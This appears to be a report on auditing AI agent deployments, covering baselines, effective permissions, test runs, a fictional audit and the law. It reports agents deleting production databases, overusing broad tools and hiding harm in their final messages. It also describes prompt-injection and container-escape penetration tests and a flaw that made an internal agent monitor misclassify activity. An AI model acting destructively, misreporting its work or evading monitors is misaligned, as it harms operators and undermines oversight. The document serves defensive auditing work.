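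The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common website flaws, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. *AI Agent Security* (Digital Applied, 2025) describes the list as identifying the ten risks with the highest impact, starting with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do. An auditor can use the list as a reminder of risks to consider, but not as a pass/fail test, because a risk such as goal hijack depends on the model, the tools and the text the agent reads.

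AIUC-1 is a certification standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insuring agents. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. Certification includes repeated technical tests, which can show how an agent behaves under attack in a way that no list of settings can. But the standard has to apply to every kind of agent, so its requirements are general and don't specify safe values for settings in Claude Code or Codex.

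The US Defense Department's July 2025 guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems is equally general, as it is about the risk-management process. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises advice from AWS and the training organisation SANS to treat written instructions to an agent as suggestions and block everything by default. The experiments with warnings and rules mostly support that advice.

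### Why no agent has its own baseline yet

No CIS Benchmark or STIG appears to cover an agent product. The updates from CIS (2026) between March and July 2026 cover operating systems, databases, cloud platforms and office software, and its November summary lists Microsoft, AWS, Kubernetes, Docker and NGINX. The August STIG releases listed in Corsec (2026) are for Android phones, Windows and a network product. The security company Kodem complains that AI code editors have no common benchmark.

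Many of these baselines still apply to the systems around an agent. The ticket agent's company could use the AWS Benchmark for its cloud account and, if it keeps its code on GitHub, the GitHub Benchmark. These baselines don't cover the agent's harness, including its approvals, tool permissions and MCP servers.

It isn't hard to write a rule for a harness in the style of a Benchmark. For the ticket tool, it might read:

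- Setting: every MCP package that the agent loads must have a fixed version.
- Reason: otherwise the publisher, or somebody who has taken over the publisher's account, can change what the agent runs.
- Check: read the configuration file and list every package without a version number.
- Fix: add the number of a version that somebody has reviewed.
- Possible side effect: the agent no longer receives security updates automatically, so somebody has to review and install them.

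Kapner and colleagues have automated a check like this one in a public scanner. Besides the exposures in complete setups, it found problems in 35 of 511 collections of skills (6.8%). But the scanner is a research tool, and no standards body has agreed on its rules. The team's experience with the "find" command also shows how easily a reasonable rule can misjudge what a product does. Pinning a package's version has no effect on a tool that runs on the publisher's own server, where an approval tied to the tool's description would give better protection.

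Keeping such a baseline current would be harder than writing it. For example, a rule about the Claude Code setting that skips permission checks would have to specify which versions it covers, because newer ones ignore that setting in project files. DISA's process for adding a product wasn't designed for software that changes this quickly. According to MITRE's *Vendor STIG Process Guide*, the vendor writes the draft and must submit work in progress within 60 days of DISA's decision to proceed and a complete first draft within 90. DISA can then accept the draft, reject it or ask for changes.

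Harness vendors are best placed to do this work because they know what each setting does and when it will change. But they also benefit from rules that their own defaults already satisfy, so an outside body should decide which rules to include. CIS has some experience with this arrangement, since IBM employees helped edit its Benchmark for IBM's cloud.

Even a perfect baseline for the harness would miss the ticket agent's worst problem. The AWS Benchmark prohibits policies that grant full administrative privileges, meaning permission to take any action on any resource in the account. The ticket agent's role would pass this rule if it allowed the agent to delete every database but not, for example, to create new users. CIS can't write a general rule against deleting live databases, because some Amazon customers have programs whose job is to delete them.

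## What a deployment-level audit should cover

Hardening baselines cover only part of the ticket agent's deployment, so an auditor needs to start with the agent's purpose and cover everything that determines what the agent can do. The table lists ten items, and the last column gives the main kind of evidence for including each one.

| Item | Question | Evidence to demand | Kind of study behind it |
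|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | What is the agent for, what access does that require, and who answers for it? | A statement from a named person, written before the auditor reads the settings | Practitioners' accounts |
| Model and harness versions | Which versions run, and can either change without the company's decision? | Version numbers from the running agent | Experiments that vary the model or harness |
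| Tools and their sources | What can the agent call, who publishes it, and can it change after approval? | A list from the running agent, with a version or hash for each tool | Scans of published settings, experiments with altered tools |
| Credentials and effective permissions | What could the agent do with everything in its reach? | Answers from the systems that issued the credentials | Breach records, incident reports |
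| Approval rules | Which actions wait for a person, and what does that person see? | Real approval requests and the time people took to answer them | Penetration tests, incident reports |
| Isolation | Which files, programs and network addresses can a command reach? | Failed attempts to get out from the inside | Penetration tests |
| Untrusted text, secrets and outbound channels | Can one session read a stranger's text, reach a secret and send data out? | A list of all three for each kind of session | Experiments with prompt injection |
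| Test and live systems | Can a test or clean-up job change live data? | A trial run in a copy, showing which database changes | Replications with matched controls |
| Logging | Could somebody reconstruct the agent's actions without asking the agent? | A known action that the auditor can find in a log the agent can't edit | Tests of products' logs, replications |
| Backup and recovery | If the agent destroyed everything it can reach, what would remain? | A timed restore, using credentials the agent doesn't have | Incident reports |

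### How deployments fail these items

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that helped a financial business check customers' identities. It had broad permissions because the access system couldn't limit a credential to one agent's task. The agent hadn't abused any tool, but the access review contained no justification for the extra permissions. One practitioner's account can't show how common this problem is. An audit should cover purpose even if the problem is rare, because without a stated purpose an auditor can't call any permission excessive.

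A deployment can fail the version item even if no one changes its configuration. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for grading agent releases, lists silent model changes by the provider among the failures specific to agents. If the settings specify a model by a general name instead of a dated release, the provider may be able to switch that name to a different model. The new model may well be better, but the auditor has not tested it.

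An audit should look closely at tools from outside the company. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, malicious or altered tools caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, depending on the model, more than any other cause. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in all three of its sessions. Some of these tools do harm as soon as the agent calls them, so the model can prevent the harm only by not calling them.

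PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, failed both the credentials item and the backup item. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and backups in one call, which led to a 30-hour outage. The agent had found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, said that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete storage. The backups were in the same storage volume as the database. An auditor would have had to check the token's permissions with Railway, because the developers would have said it was for domains.

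Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. The company has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API (Railway, 2026). Abdelwahab reports on the company's blog that Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but PocketOS couldn't have counted on that.

Approval rules and isolation can fail even when their design seems sound. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products, with permission, in 2025. One product repairs bugs reported on GitHub, much like the ticket agent. Its developers reasoned that a user who tags a report for the agent consents to everything the agent then does. But an attacker could hide instructions in a link with no visible text, so the user would see an ordinary bug report while the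 agent read the instructions.

The developers had also limited the agent to a list of approved commands. They banned the "find" option that runs other programs, but another "find" option also runs them, as does the text-editing command "sed". Once the testers could run their own commands, they connected from the agent's container to an outside server and reached storage that held copies of other repositories. In the other product, files survived from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read another's data. Two products are too few to establish how common such faults are, but these cases show why an auditor should try to get out of the container instead of just noting that there is one.

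Goel tested an agent that had access to untrusted text, secrets and a way to send data out. He ran it with GPT-5.1 ten times in each of several scenarios. When a project file contained planted instructions, the agent leaked secrets in nine runs, and a filter for such instructions reduced this to five. In another scenario, the agent leaked secrets from its environment in all ten runs, but in none after Goel removed them. Removing the secrets was almost certain to work, since an agent can't leak what it can't reach. That makes the approach useful to operators, who can prevent such leaks by removing any one of the three elements, whether or not the model recognises an attack.

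The ticket agent fails the item on test and live systems, as Replit's agent did.

Logging can fail even when it is turned on. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no programming, didn't log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication and logging settings for at least four weeks in 2025. Somebody could therefore have opened an agent to strangers without leaving a record. Microsoft fixed this by October 5, but in March 2026 Copilot Studio was again logging two of the four affected kinds of event only some of the time. An auditor should therefore make a harmless change and check that it appears in the log.

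An audit should include a log of the agent's actions, because the agent's own account can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

### Turning a written check into a query

A company with hundreds of agents can't have a person read every setting. Microsoft has published a list of ten misconfigurations it often sees in Copilot Studio agents, with one or more ready-made database queries for finding each. Microsoft gives no counts, so the list doesn't show which are most common or most harmful.

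| Misconfiguration | What the queries look for | What a person must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing too broadly | Agents open to the whole organisation or beyond | Does everyone need this agent? |
| No authentication | Agents that anyone can use without logging in | Is the agent for the public? |
| Risky web requests | Unencrypted addresses, unusual ports, calls that bypass Microsoft's own connectors | Does the job require this address? |
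| Email that could leak data | Email tools whose inputs the model fills in, mail to outside addresses | May the agent choose who receives mail? |
| Dormant agents and connections | Agents without use or changes for 30 days, unused actions | Does anybody still need them? |
| Author authentication | Agents and tools that run with their creator's credentials | Should every user have the creator's access? |
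| Hard-coded credentials | Text in the form of a key or password | Does the credential work, and what does it open? |
| MCP tools | Every agent that has one | Does the purpose require this tool? |
| No instructions | Published agents with an empty instruction field | What should the agent do? |
| Orphaned agents | Owners whose accounts are disabled | Who takes over, or should the agent go? |

Take the check "no agent works without a login unless it is for the public". The query in Microsoft's documentation carries it out in four steps:

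1. Take the latest record of each agent, because the table also keeps older ones.
2. Remove deleted agents.
3. Keep the agents whose authentication type is "None".
4. List their names, creators and owners, so that somebody can ask whether public access is intentional.

Without the first step, the query would flag an agent even if its owner had turned on authentication last month. An empty result could mean that every agent passes, or that the company never connected the services that fill the table. Microsoft has replaced the table with a new one that uses different names for some columns, so an auditor has to check that an old query still works.

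A query may not do what its documentation describes. One query is supposed to find web requests to ports other than 443 or 80, but the code excludes only 443, so it also flags an address that specifies port 80. Another searches for passwords and keys in an agent's tools and topics (its scripted conversations), but the code skips any agent that doesn't have both tools and topics, so it would miss a password in a topic if the agent had no tools. An auditor can catch such errors by building one agent that should fail and one that should pass, then running the query on both.

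The ten findings also overlap. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten risks in one example, a help-desk agent that a support worker connects to a company database and leaves without authentication. *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, an index of the queries, explains that an agent without authentication uses its creator's identity to open protected resources. A stranger who finds the help-desk agent may therefore get the support worker's access to the database, although the authentication setting does not identify the worker or the database.

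### Working out effective permissions

Reading settings files is a weak way to find excessive access. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reruns a benchmark in which a method must flag which of 1,187 agent configurations grant more privilege than the task needs. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of problems found, and 1 is perfect. Rules based on OWASP's list of agent risks scored 0.654, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. On MCP configurations, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. A language model supplied many of the reference answers, so some may be wrong, but an auditor could hardly rely on rules that perform like this.

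A settings file lists tools, but a tool's power depends on the credential behind it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates what an agent can invoke from what it is allowed to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example with GitHub. If a user signs in with an older type of access token that covers repositories, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. The settings file might show all of this access as a single entry.

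To work out the effective permissions, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Search everything the agent's programs can read for credentials, including environment variables, files, saved logins and the machine's cloud role.
2. Ask the system that issued each credential what it allows, including permissions inherited from groups and roles.
3. Add what the agent can cause other systems to do for it.
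4. Subtract only what something outside the model enforces, such as a sandbox or a company-wide policy. Written instructions don't count.
5. If these permissions lead to another credential, repeat the steps with that one, until nothing new turns up.
6. Subtract the access that the stated purpose requires. The remainder is excessive.

A search for credentials often turns up unexpected ones. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that an audit of several agents at a healthcare company found twelve credentials in a file that one machine loads whenever somebody opens a command line. The auditor was itself an AI agent with access to every machine, so the company made sure it couldn't change the record of its own actions.

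Step 3 is easy to forget. Each permission looks harmless in a list, so the auditor has to follow what the agent could do with several of them in a row. Goel points out that an agent in a tight sandbox may still be able to start a release pipeline, a service that runs with production credentials to test new code and install it on the live site. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that an agent without access to sensitive data may have the authority to approve somebody else's access.

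A list of permitted actions can include only the right ones and still allow too much access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that what a support assistant should see depends on the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. A role that can read customer records covers every customer, not just the one who filed the ticket.

### Running the agent in its real configuration

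Effective permissions show what an agent could do, but its actual behaviour depends on the model, the harness and the task, so an auditor can't determine it from a settings file. *Auditable Agents* (2026) acknowledges that a scan before deployment can find a missing log or approval step but can't guarantee how the agent behaves when it runs. In *AgentStripes*, Naik and colleagues let a release earn at most two of seven grades from code and documentation alone. Any higher grade requires a demonstration of its safety behaviour in actual runs.

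An agent may use broad access even when narrower access would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents 544 tasks with six tools each. Three had narrow privileges, three had broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the 11 models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of the tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

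Temporary errors made the use of overly broad tools much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had. An audit that tests the agent only when no tools fail would miss most of this behaviour. Labels showing how powerful each tool is help somewhat, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that they often delay the use of a broad tool instead of preventing it, particularly after a failure.

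An auditor can adapt the method of Wang and colleagues to a single deployment:

1. Copy the environment, with invented data and with credentials that have the same permissions in a separate account. Keep the model, harness, tools and settings as they are.
2. Choose ordinary tasks, preferably from the agent's past work, and let some tool calls fail with a timeout.
3. Plant a hazard, and make another copy that lacks only this hazard.
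4. Run a reckless script in both copies to check that only the hazard makes the harm possible. If the script can't cause any harm, a clean result from the agent would mean nothing.
5. Run the agent many times in both copies. After each run, have a program inspect the databases, files and outgoing traffic.

The auditor can use the list of excessive permissions to decide which hazards to plant. For instance, if the agent can delete backups, the auditor could fill the disk and see what the agent deletes.

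Testing an agent in the operator's actual harness can matter. Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests in a simple harness of their own, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 once deleted the live records in the Replit replication. In Claude Code, the same model asked for permission and deleted nothing in three sessions. Three sessions are too few to attribute the difference to the harness, and across ten replications agents caused harm about equally often in both harnesses. But a company that runs Claude Code would still prefer test results from the harness it uses.

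This kind of testing needn't be expensive. Rerunning all of Wang and colleagues' replications on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. Building a faithful copy of a company's systems will usually cost far more than running the tests.

### An audit of the ticket agent

Suppose the fictional company hires an auditor. All the results below are invented.

The auditor first asks what the agent is for. The engineer who set it up has moved to another team, and nobody is sure who is responsible now. The head of engineering writes that the agent fixes bugs from customer tickets and proposes changes, which a programmer reviews before they go live. To do this, it needs to read tickets, edit one repository, create and delete test databases, and download code packages. It does not need access to production data, so the main criterion is that nothing the agent can reach should be able to delete that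 data.

Reading the settings takes an hour and reveals the unrestricted shell, the ticket tool without a fixed version, the open network and the missing approval for test runs, but not the worst problems.

The auditor then works out the effective permissions. The cloud provider confirms that the agent's role can delete the live database and its backups. The agent's machine also has a GitHub token from the engineer's old login, which can change every repository the engineer had access to. The agent can edit the file that defines the release pipeline, and the pipeline holds a credential for the live site. Narrowing the cloud role alone would therefore still leave the agent an indirect route to the database through the pipeline.

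Next, the auditor copies the environment and runs the test suite once without the agent. The orders disappear from the copy of the live database, which leads the auditor to the forgotten settings file. Because this hazard already exists, the auditor doesn't need to plant one. The agent then works on ten old tickets, three times each. It wipes the orders in 12 of 30 runs. In most of the other 18, it had read the settings file first or had run only the tests for the part it had changed. In a second copy, where the tests have their own database, the agent never wipes the orders.

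In 30 more runs, each ticket includes a planted request to send a key to an outside address. The agent complies twice.

The auditor rates a finding high if one ordinary mistake or one planted instruction could lead to the loss of live data or secrets, and medium if the finding makes such a loss more likely or harder to notice.

| Finding | Severity | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests delete the live database | High | Remove the old settings file and give the tests their own database | Passed: the tests leave live data unchanged |
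| The cloud role can delete the live database and its backups | High | Limit the role to test databases and move the backups to a separate account | Passed: the provider refuses both deletions, and a restore takes 50 minutes |
| The agent can change the release pipeline | High | Require a programmer's approval for changes to the pipeline file | Failed at first, passed after a second fix |
| Strangers' tickets, a powerful token and an open network meet in one session | High | Replace the token with one for a single repository, run the agent in a container, and permit only listed addresses | Passed, with one accepted risk |
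| The ticket tool can change without notice | Medium | Fix the version and tie approval to a hash of the tool's description | Passed: an altered tool doesn't load |
| The agent can edit its own log | Medium | Send a copy to an account the agent can't reach | Passed: the auditor finds a test entry there |
| Nobody owns the agent | Medium | The head of engineering takes responsibility | Passed |

A retest should attack the fix, as the pipeline shows. The new approval rule protected the main version of the code, but the pipeline also ran for unfinished versions. The auditor's script put a changed pipeline file into an unfinished version and received the credential for the live site. The company then withheld the credential from every version that a programmer hadn't approved, and the script failed.

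The accepted risk concerns GitHub, which has to be on the list of permitted addresses. An attacker could put a key to their own GitHub account in a ticket and ask the agent to upload the company's code to that account. Blocking this would require a filter that parses GitHub traffic. The company instead sets an alert for large uploads, and the head of engineering signs the decision.

The auditor leaves two of the original settings unchanged. The agent keeps its shell, because repairing code requires many different programs and a list of approved commands is easy to get around. Test runs still need no approval, because once the tests can't reach live data, programmers asked to approve every run would mostly learn to do so without checking.

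After the fixes, the agent works through the ten tickets three more times and causes no harm in any of the 30 runs. To check whether the agent has also become more careful, the auditor puts the forgotten settings file back into the copy but keeps the narrow role. The agent starts the destructive tests in 11 of 30 runs, and the cloud provider refuses the deletion every time. The model is as careless as before, but its mistakes no longer delete the company's orders.

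The deployment fails the audit before the fixes. After them, it passes for the stated purpose, with the versions and settings the auditor recorded and the one accepted risk.

### What 30 clean runs prove

A result of zero harmful runs in 30 doesn't mean that the rate of harm is zero. If the agent caused harm in 11% of runs, there would still be about a 3% chance of seeing none in 30. Wang and colleagues use the Wilson method to calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. For a result of zero in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

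1.96² / (n + 1.96²), or about 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

With 30 runs this gives 3.84 / 33.84, or about 11%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

If the ticket agent handles 200 tickets a month, a rate of 11% would mean 22 harmful runs in that time. The true rate may be far lower, but 30 runs are too few to show that. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Three runs on each of ten tickets give less information than runs on 30 different tickets, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger than calculated.

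The cloud provider refuses to delete the live database whatever the agent tries, so the company doesn't have to rely on this bound there. The chance of losing the database that way depends on the provider's controls and on the agent's role keeping its narrow permissions. The bound matters for harm that no setting blocks, such as a repair that quietly charges customers the wrong price, if the auditor's program checks for that harm.

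The main reason to fix permissions before running hundreds of tests is that a narrow role rules out one kind of harm almost completely, while each further test lowers the bound by less than the one before.

### What remains unknown about the model

After a clean result, the auditor still doesn't know several things about the ticket agent's model:

- How it handles hazards that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code through ten replications of destructive accidents. Neither caused harm in nine of them. In the tenth, the agent had to copy files and then delete the originals, but some of the files were only placeholders for data stored online. Both products destroyed the data in every session. An auditor who had chosen the other nine would have reported a perfect score.
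- How it responds to an attacker who adapts. The planted tickets contained one kind of request. A real attacker could try hundreds of versions and keep the one that works.
- Whether it would behave the same way if it didn't suspect a test. The copy contains invented customers, and a model may notice. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 showed that a model's written beliefs about its surroundings are a poor guide to what it will do.
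- How it behaves in long or unusual sessions, for example after the harness has shortened the conversation and dropped an instruction.
- Whether it would look for a way around a barrier if it had a stronger reason to. The ticket agent stopped when the cloud provider refused the deletion, but it could still finish most of its repairs. It might search harder if the refusal made the task impossible.
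- Whether its ordinary output is sound. An agent can leave every database intact and still write code with a security flaw, which the reviewing programmer may not catch.
- How much harm it would do in another company's deployment, where the role may be broader.

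## Who audits a deployment and how long the result holds

The fictional company chose to hire an auditor, although no AI law required it to. The clean result applies to the ticket agent as it was on the day of the retest, and several other companies can change parts of the deployment the next day.

### Who controls which settings

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that isolates customers from one another, while the customer looks after its own data, roles and settings. In the Capital One breach, Amazon was responsible for the metadata service, and the bank was responsible for the firewall and its broad role.

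There is no standard division of responsibility between vendors and customers for agents yet. Ansari compared the May 2026 documentation of four platforms for building agents and found that only OpenAI offered a ready-made sandbox. Amazon, Anthropic and Google left sandboxing to the customer. For example, Anthropic's Bash tool defines how a model requests a command, but the customer supplies the machine that runs it and decides what else that machine can access. The classification is debatable for Google, whose platform also has sandboxes for running code. The comparison also excludes finished products, some of which, such as Codex, include a sandbox. Still, a company that moves its agent to another platform may have to build a protection that the old vendor supplied.

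The vendor's part is also less predictable than in the cloud. A cloud provider that refuses a deletion today will refuse it tomorrow unless somebody changes the role, but a model developer can't promise that the model will never attempt one. No party takes full responsibility for text from strangers. The ticket tool's publisher passes on whatever customers write, the model developer trains the model to resist planted instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will, and the company can't read every ticket before the agent does.

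Only the operator can give a single auditor access to the cloud account, the harness and the code, so the operator should usually commission the audit. Vendors hold some of the evidence, such as what changed in a new version of the model, and a contract can require them to share it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and check that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties overlap with a deployment audit, but the deployer doesn't have to let an outsider check that it has met them.

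The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics now have until December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products has until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

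The ticket agent isn't a high-risk system, because repairing a shop's code isn't among the uses the Act lists. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made these changes, also clarifies that a system meant only for automation or convenience has no "safety function" in a product. So the Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, but the damage the ticket agent can do depends on its cloud role.

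A deployer's duties can change with the system's purpose, even if the model stays the same. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that deployers take on a provider's obligations if they repurpose somebody else's system for a high-risk use. This could apply to a company that buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants.

State laws in the US apply to developers of frontier models, the models that take the most computing power to train. Large developers must publish transparency reports and send assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents to the state (DLA Piper, 2026). Only Illinois also requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

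| Law | Who has duties | Applies from | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products | An outside body checks some biometric systems and products before sale |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | January 1, 2027 | None |
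| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 2027 for some duties, 2028 for the audit | Every year, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for this, but the developer can require the review to take place on its premises.

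The audit report must also assess the developer's "internal controls", which the Illinois Act doesn't define. One auditor might test what the developer's own agents can access, since a safety framework has to cover the developer's internal use of its models. Another might only check which managers approve what.

Neither auditor would examine a customer's settings. In the Illinois Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others, so a review of deployment decisions is a review of releases. The risks covered are also far larger than most accidents with agents. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If losing its orders cost the fictional company $2 million, the damage would be 1/500 of the $1 billion threshold.

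These four laws therefore leave many deployments without any duty to have an independent audit:

- Ordinary business agents such as the ticket agent, however much they can delete.
- Most high-risk systems once they are in use, even though their deployers have other duties.
- Harnesses and tools from companies that don't train frontier models.
- Agents built on models from developers below the size limits.

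Other rules can still apply. A bank regulator fined Capital One without relying on AI law, and a customer or insurer can require an audit by contract.

### What makes an audit go out of date

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that staff in an aerospace company's legal department built for themselves. When asked, no one could say how they would find out if it stopped working correctly or who would receive the alert. The staff knew their legal work well but had no training in maintaining software. Such an agent can keep producing plausible answers after it has lost access to a source or its model has changed.

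A deployment can soon differ from the one that was audited, even if each part rarely changes. Suppose it has eight parts, such as the model, the harness and various tools and roles, and each has a 5% chance of changing in any week. If the changes are independent, the chance that all eight are unchanged is 0.95⁸, or 66%, after one week, 19% after four weeks and less than 1% after three months. Most of these changes will be harmless, so a full audit after each one would waste money, but a yearly audit will almost certainly be out of date for most of the year.

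A stronger model can get past existing limits, even if it makes fewer mistakes in ordinary work. Some barriers hold only because the model doesn't find a way around them. The AI Security Institute's hardened network, for example, stopped an older model but not a newer one. An auditor should therefore use the new model to try again to get past each barrier.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest several events that could prompt a new review of an AI developer, including more capable models, wider tool access, changed permissions or monitoring, and serious incidents. For an ordinary deployment, the triggers might look like this:

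| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New purpose, or a new group of people whose text the agent reads | The whole audit |
| New model, or signs that the provider has altered the current one | Test runs and attempts to get past barriers |
| New harness version | Approval rules, isolation, logging and test runs |
| New tool, or a changed description of an old one | The tool's source, its credential and the paths by which data could leave |
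| New credential or wider role | Effective permissions |
| An incident, or a control that failed | That control, in every deployment that uses it |
| The owner leaves | Ownership, and any credentials the owner created |
| None of these for a year | The whole audit, in case somebody missed a change |

Triggers work only if somebody notices the change. A program can check every night whether versions, tool descriptions and permissions still match the audited ones. Silent model updates are harder to detect. Ansari reports that OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model, but a change in behaviour under the same name may come without notice. To look for such changes, the company deploying the agent could rerun a fixed set of tasks every week. If an update raised the rate of harmful runs from zero to 10%, ten runs would have a 65% chance of showing at least one, and twenty would have an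 88% chance. Smaller changes would usually take longer to detect.

The tools for these tests can also be discontinued. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, to shut down on November 30, 2026.

### Readiness contracts

Levy and Berger propose that each agent have a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that must hold before people rely on it. The owner lists everything the agent depends on. A program then checks the conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, and reports any failure to the person responsible. If the agent does important work, a failure can also suspend it.

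Their example is an agent that extracts information from technical documents. Its contract has five conditions:

1. The agent can reach its source documents and their index.
2. Typical searches return current, relevant material.
3. The tools run and return the expected fields.
4. The output has the required structure.
5. The agent has a valid owner, and somebody to alert if there is a problem.

The ticket agent could have met similar conditions just before it deleted the orders. The proposal's permission check tests whether the permissions the agent needs are still active, so it would detect a missing permission but not an excessive one. To use the method for safety, the company would have to add prohibitions, such as "no credential within the agent's reach can delete live data".

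Levy and Berger built a prototype that uses a language model to assess an agent from its description, configuration and records of its work. It reached the expected conclusion in all six test scenarios, which included a missing document and an agent without an owner. In one scenario, it couldn't access the agent's private settings and correctly did not report them as verified. But Levy and Berger invented the scenarios and chose the right answers themselves, and they haven't measured how many real faults the prototype would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. The prototype also doesn't run on a schedule by itself, and its assessments can drift because the model it depends on may change.

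The access an auditor needs depends on the condition being checked. An owner can supply example tasks and say who is responsible, but checking a role requires permission to query the cloud provider, and checking a hosted agent's settings may require an administrator. A condition that nobody can check should stay marked "unknown".

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators much deeper access to frontier AI developers. Embedded evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices and have about the same access as its own risk assessors. They could test live systems, question staff and read internal records such as incident reports. The proposal covers three areas: how the developer monitors its own agents, what those agents can access, and whether its models are aligned. The first two amount to a deployment audit of those agents.

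METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Changing a single variable made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which greatly reduced the chance that anybody would monitor that activity. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote test of the model wouldn't have revealed it, because the flaw was in the monitoring system.

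The second assessment shows how much work such access can create. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned two days on site and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, and the AI analysis cost roughly $400,000. Even so, they couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

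Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, with public reports at least every quarter, because a developer's systems change between visits. They compare this with American nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. But as far as the researchers know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of internal agents' permissions and security controls.

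The ticket agent's company would have little need for a resident evaluator, since automatic checks and an occasional visit could provide most of the benefit. At a frontier developer, a mistake could affect far more people because agents may be able to access model weights and the systems that train new models.

### Checking a sample of a large fleet

A company with 2,000 deployments can audit a random sample of them. The auditor first chooses a criterion, such as whether any credential within an agent's reach can delete live data. Suppose 5% of the fleet would fail. Each randomly chosen deployment then has a 95% chance of passing, and the chance that 59 in a row pass is:

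0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5%. If all 59 pass, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. With 58 deployments, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high. Lower limits need much larger samples:

| Failure rate to rule out | Deployments that must all pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The Wilson formula used for the ticket agent's test runs would give an upper limit of about 6% for 59 clean results. Its limit is higher mainly because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range, while this calculation puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

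The required sample size depends little on the size of the fleet unless the fleet is small. In a fleet of 100, a sample of 45 with no failures would rule out five or more failures in the fleet. In the fleet of 2,000, a failure rate just below 5% means almost 100 faulty deployments.

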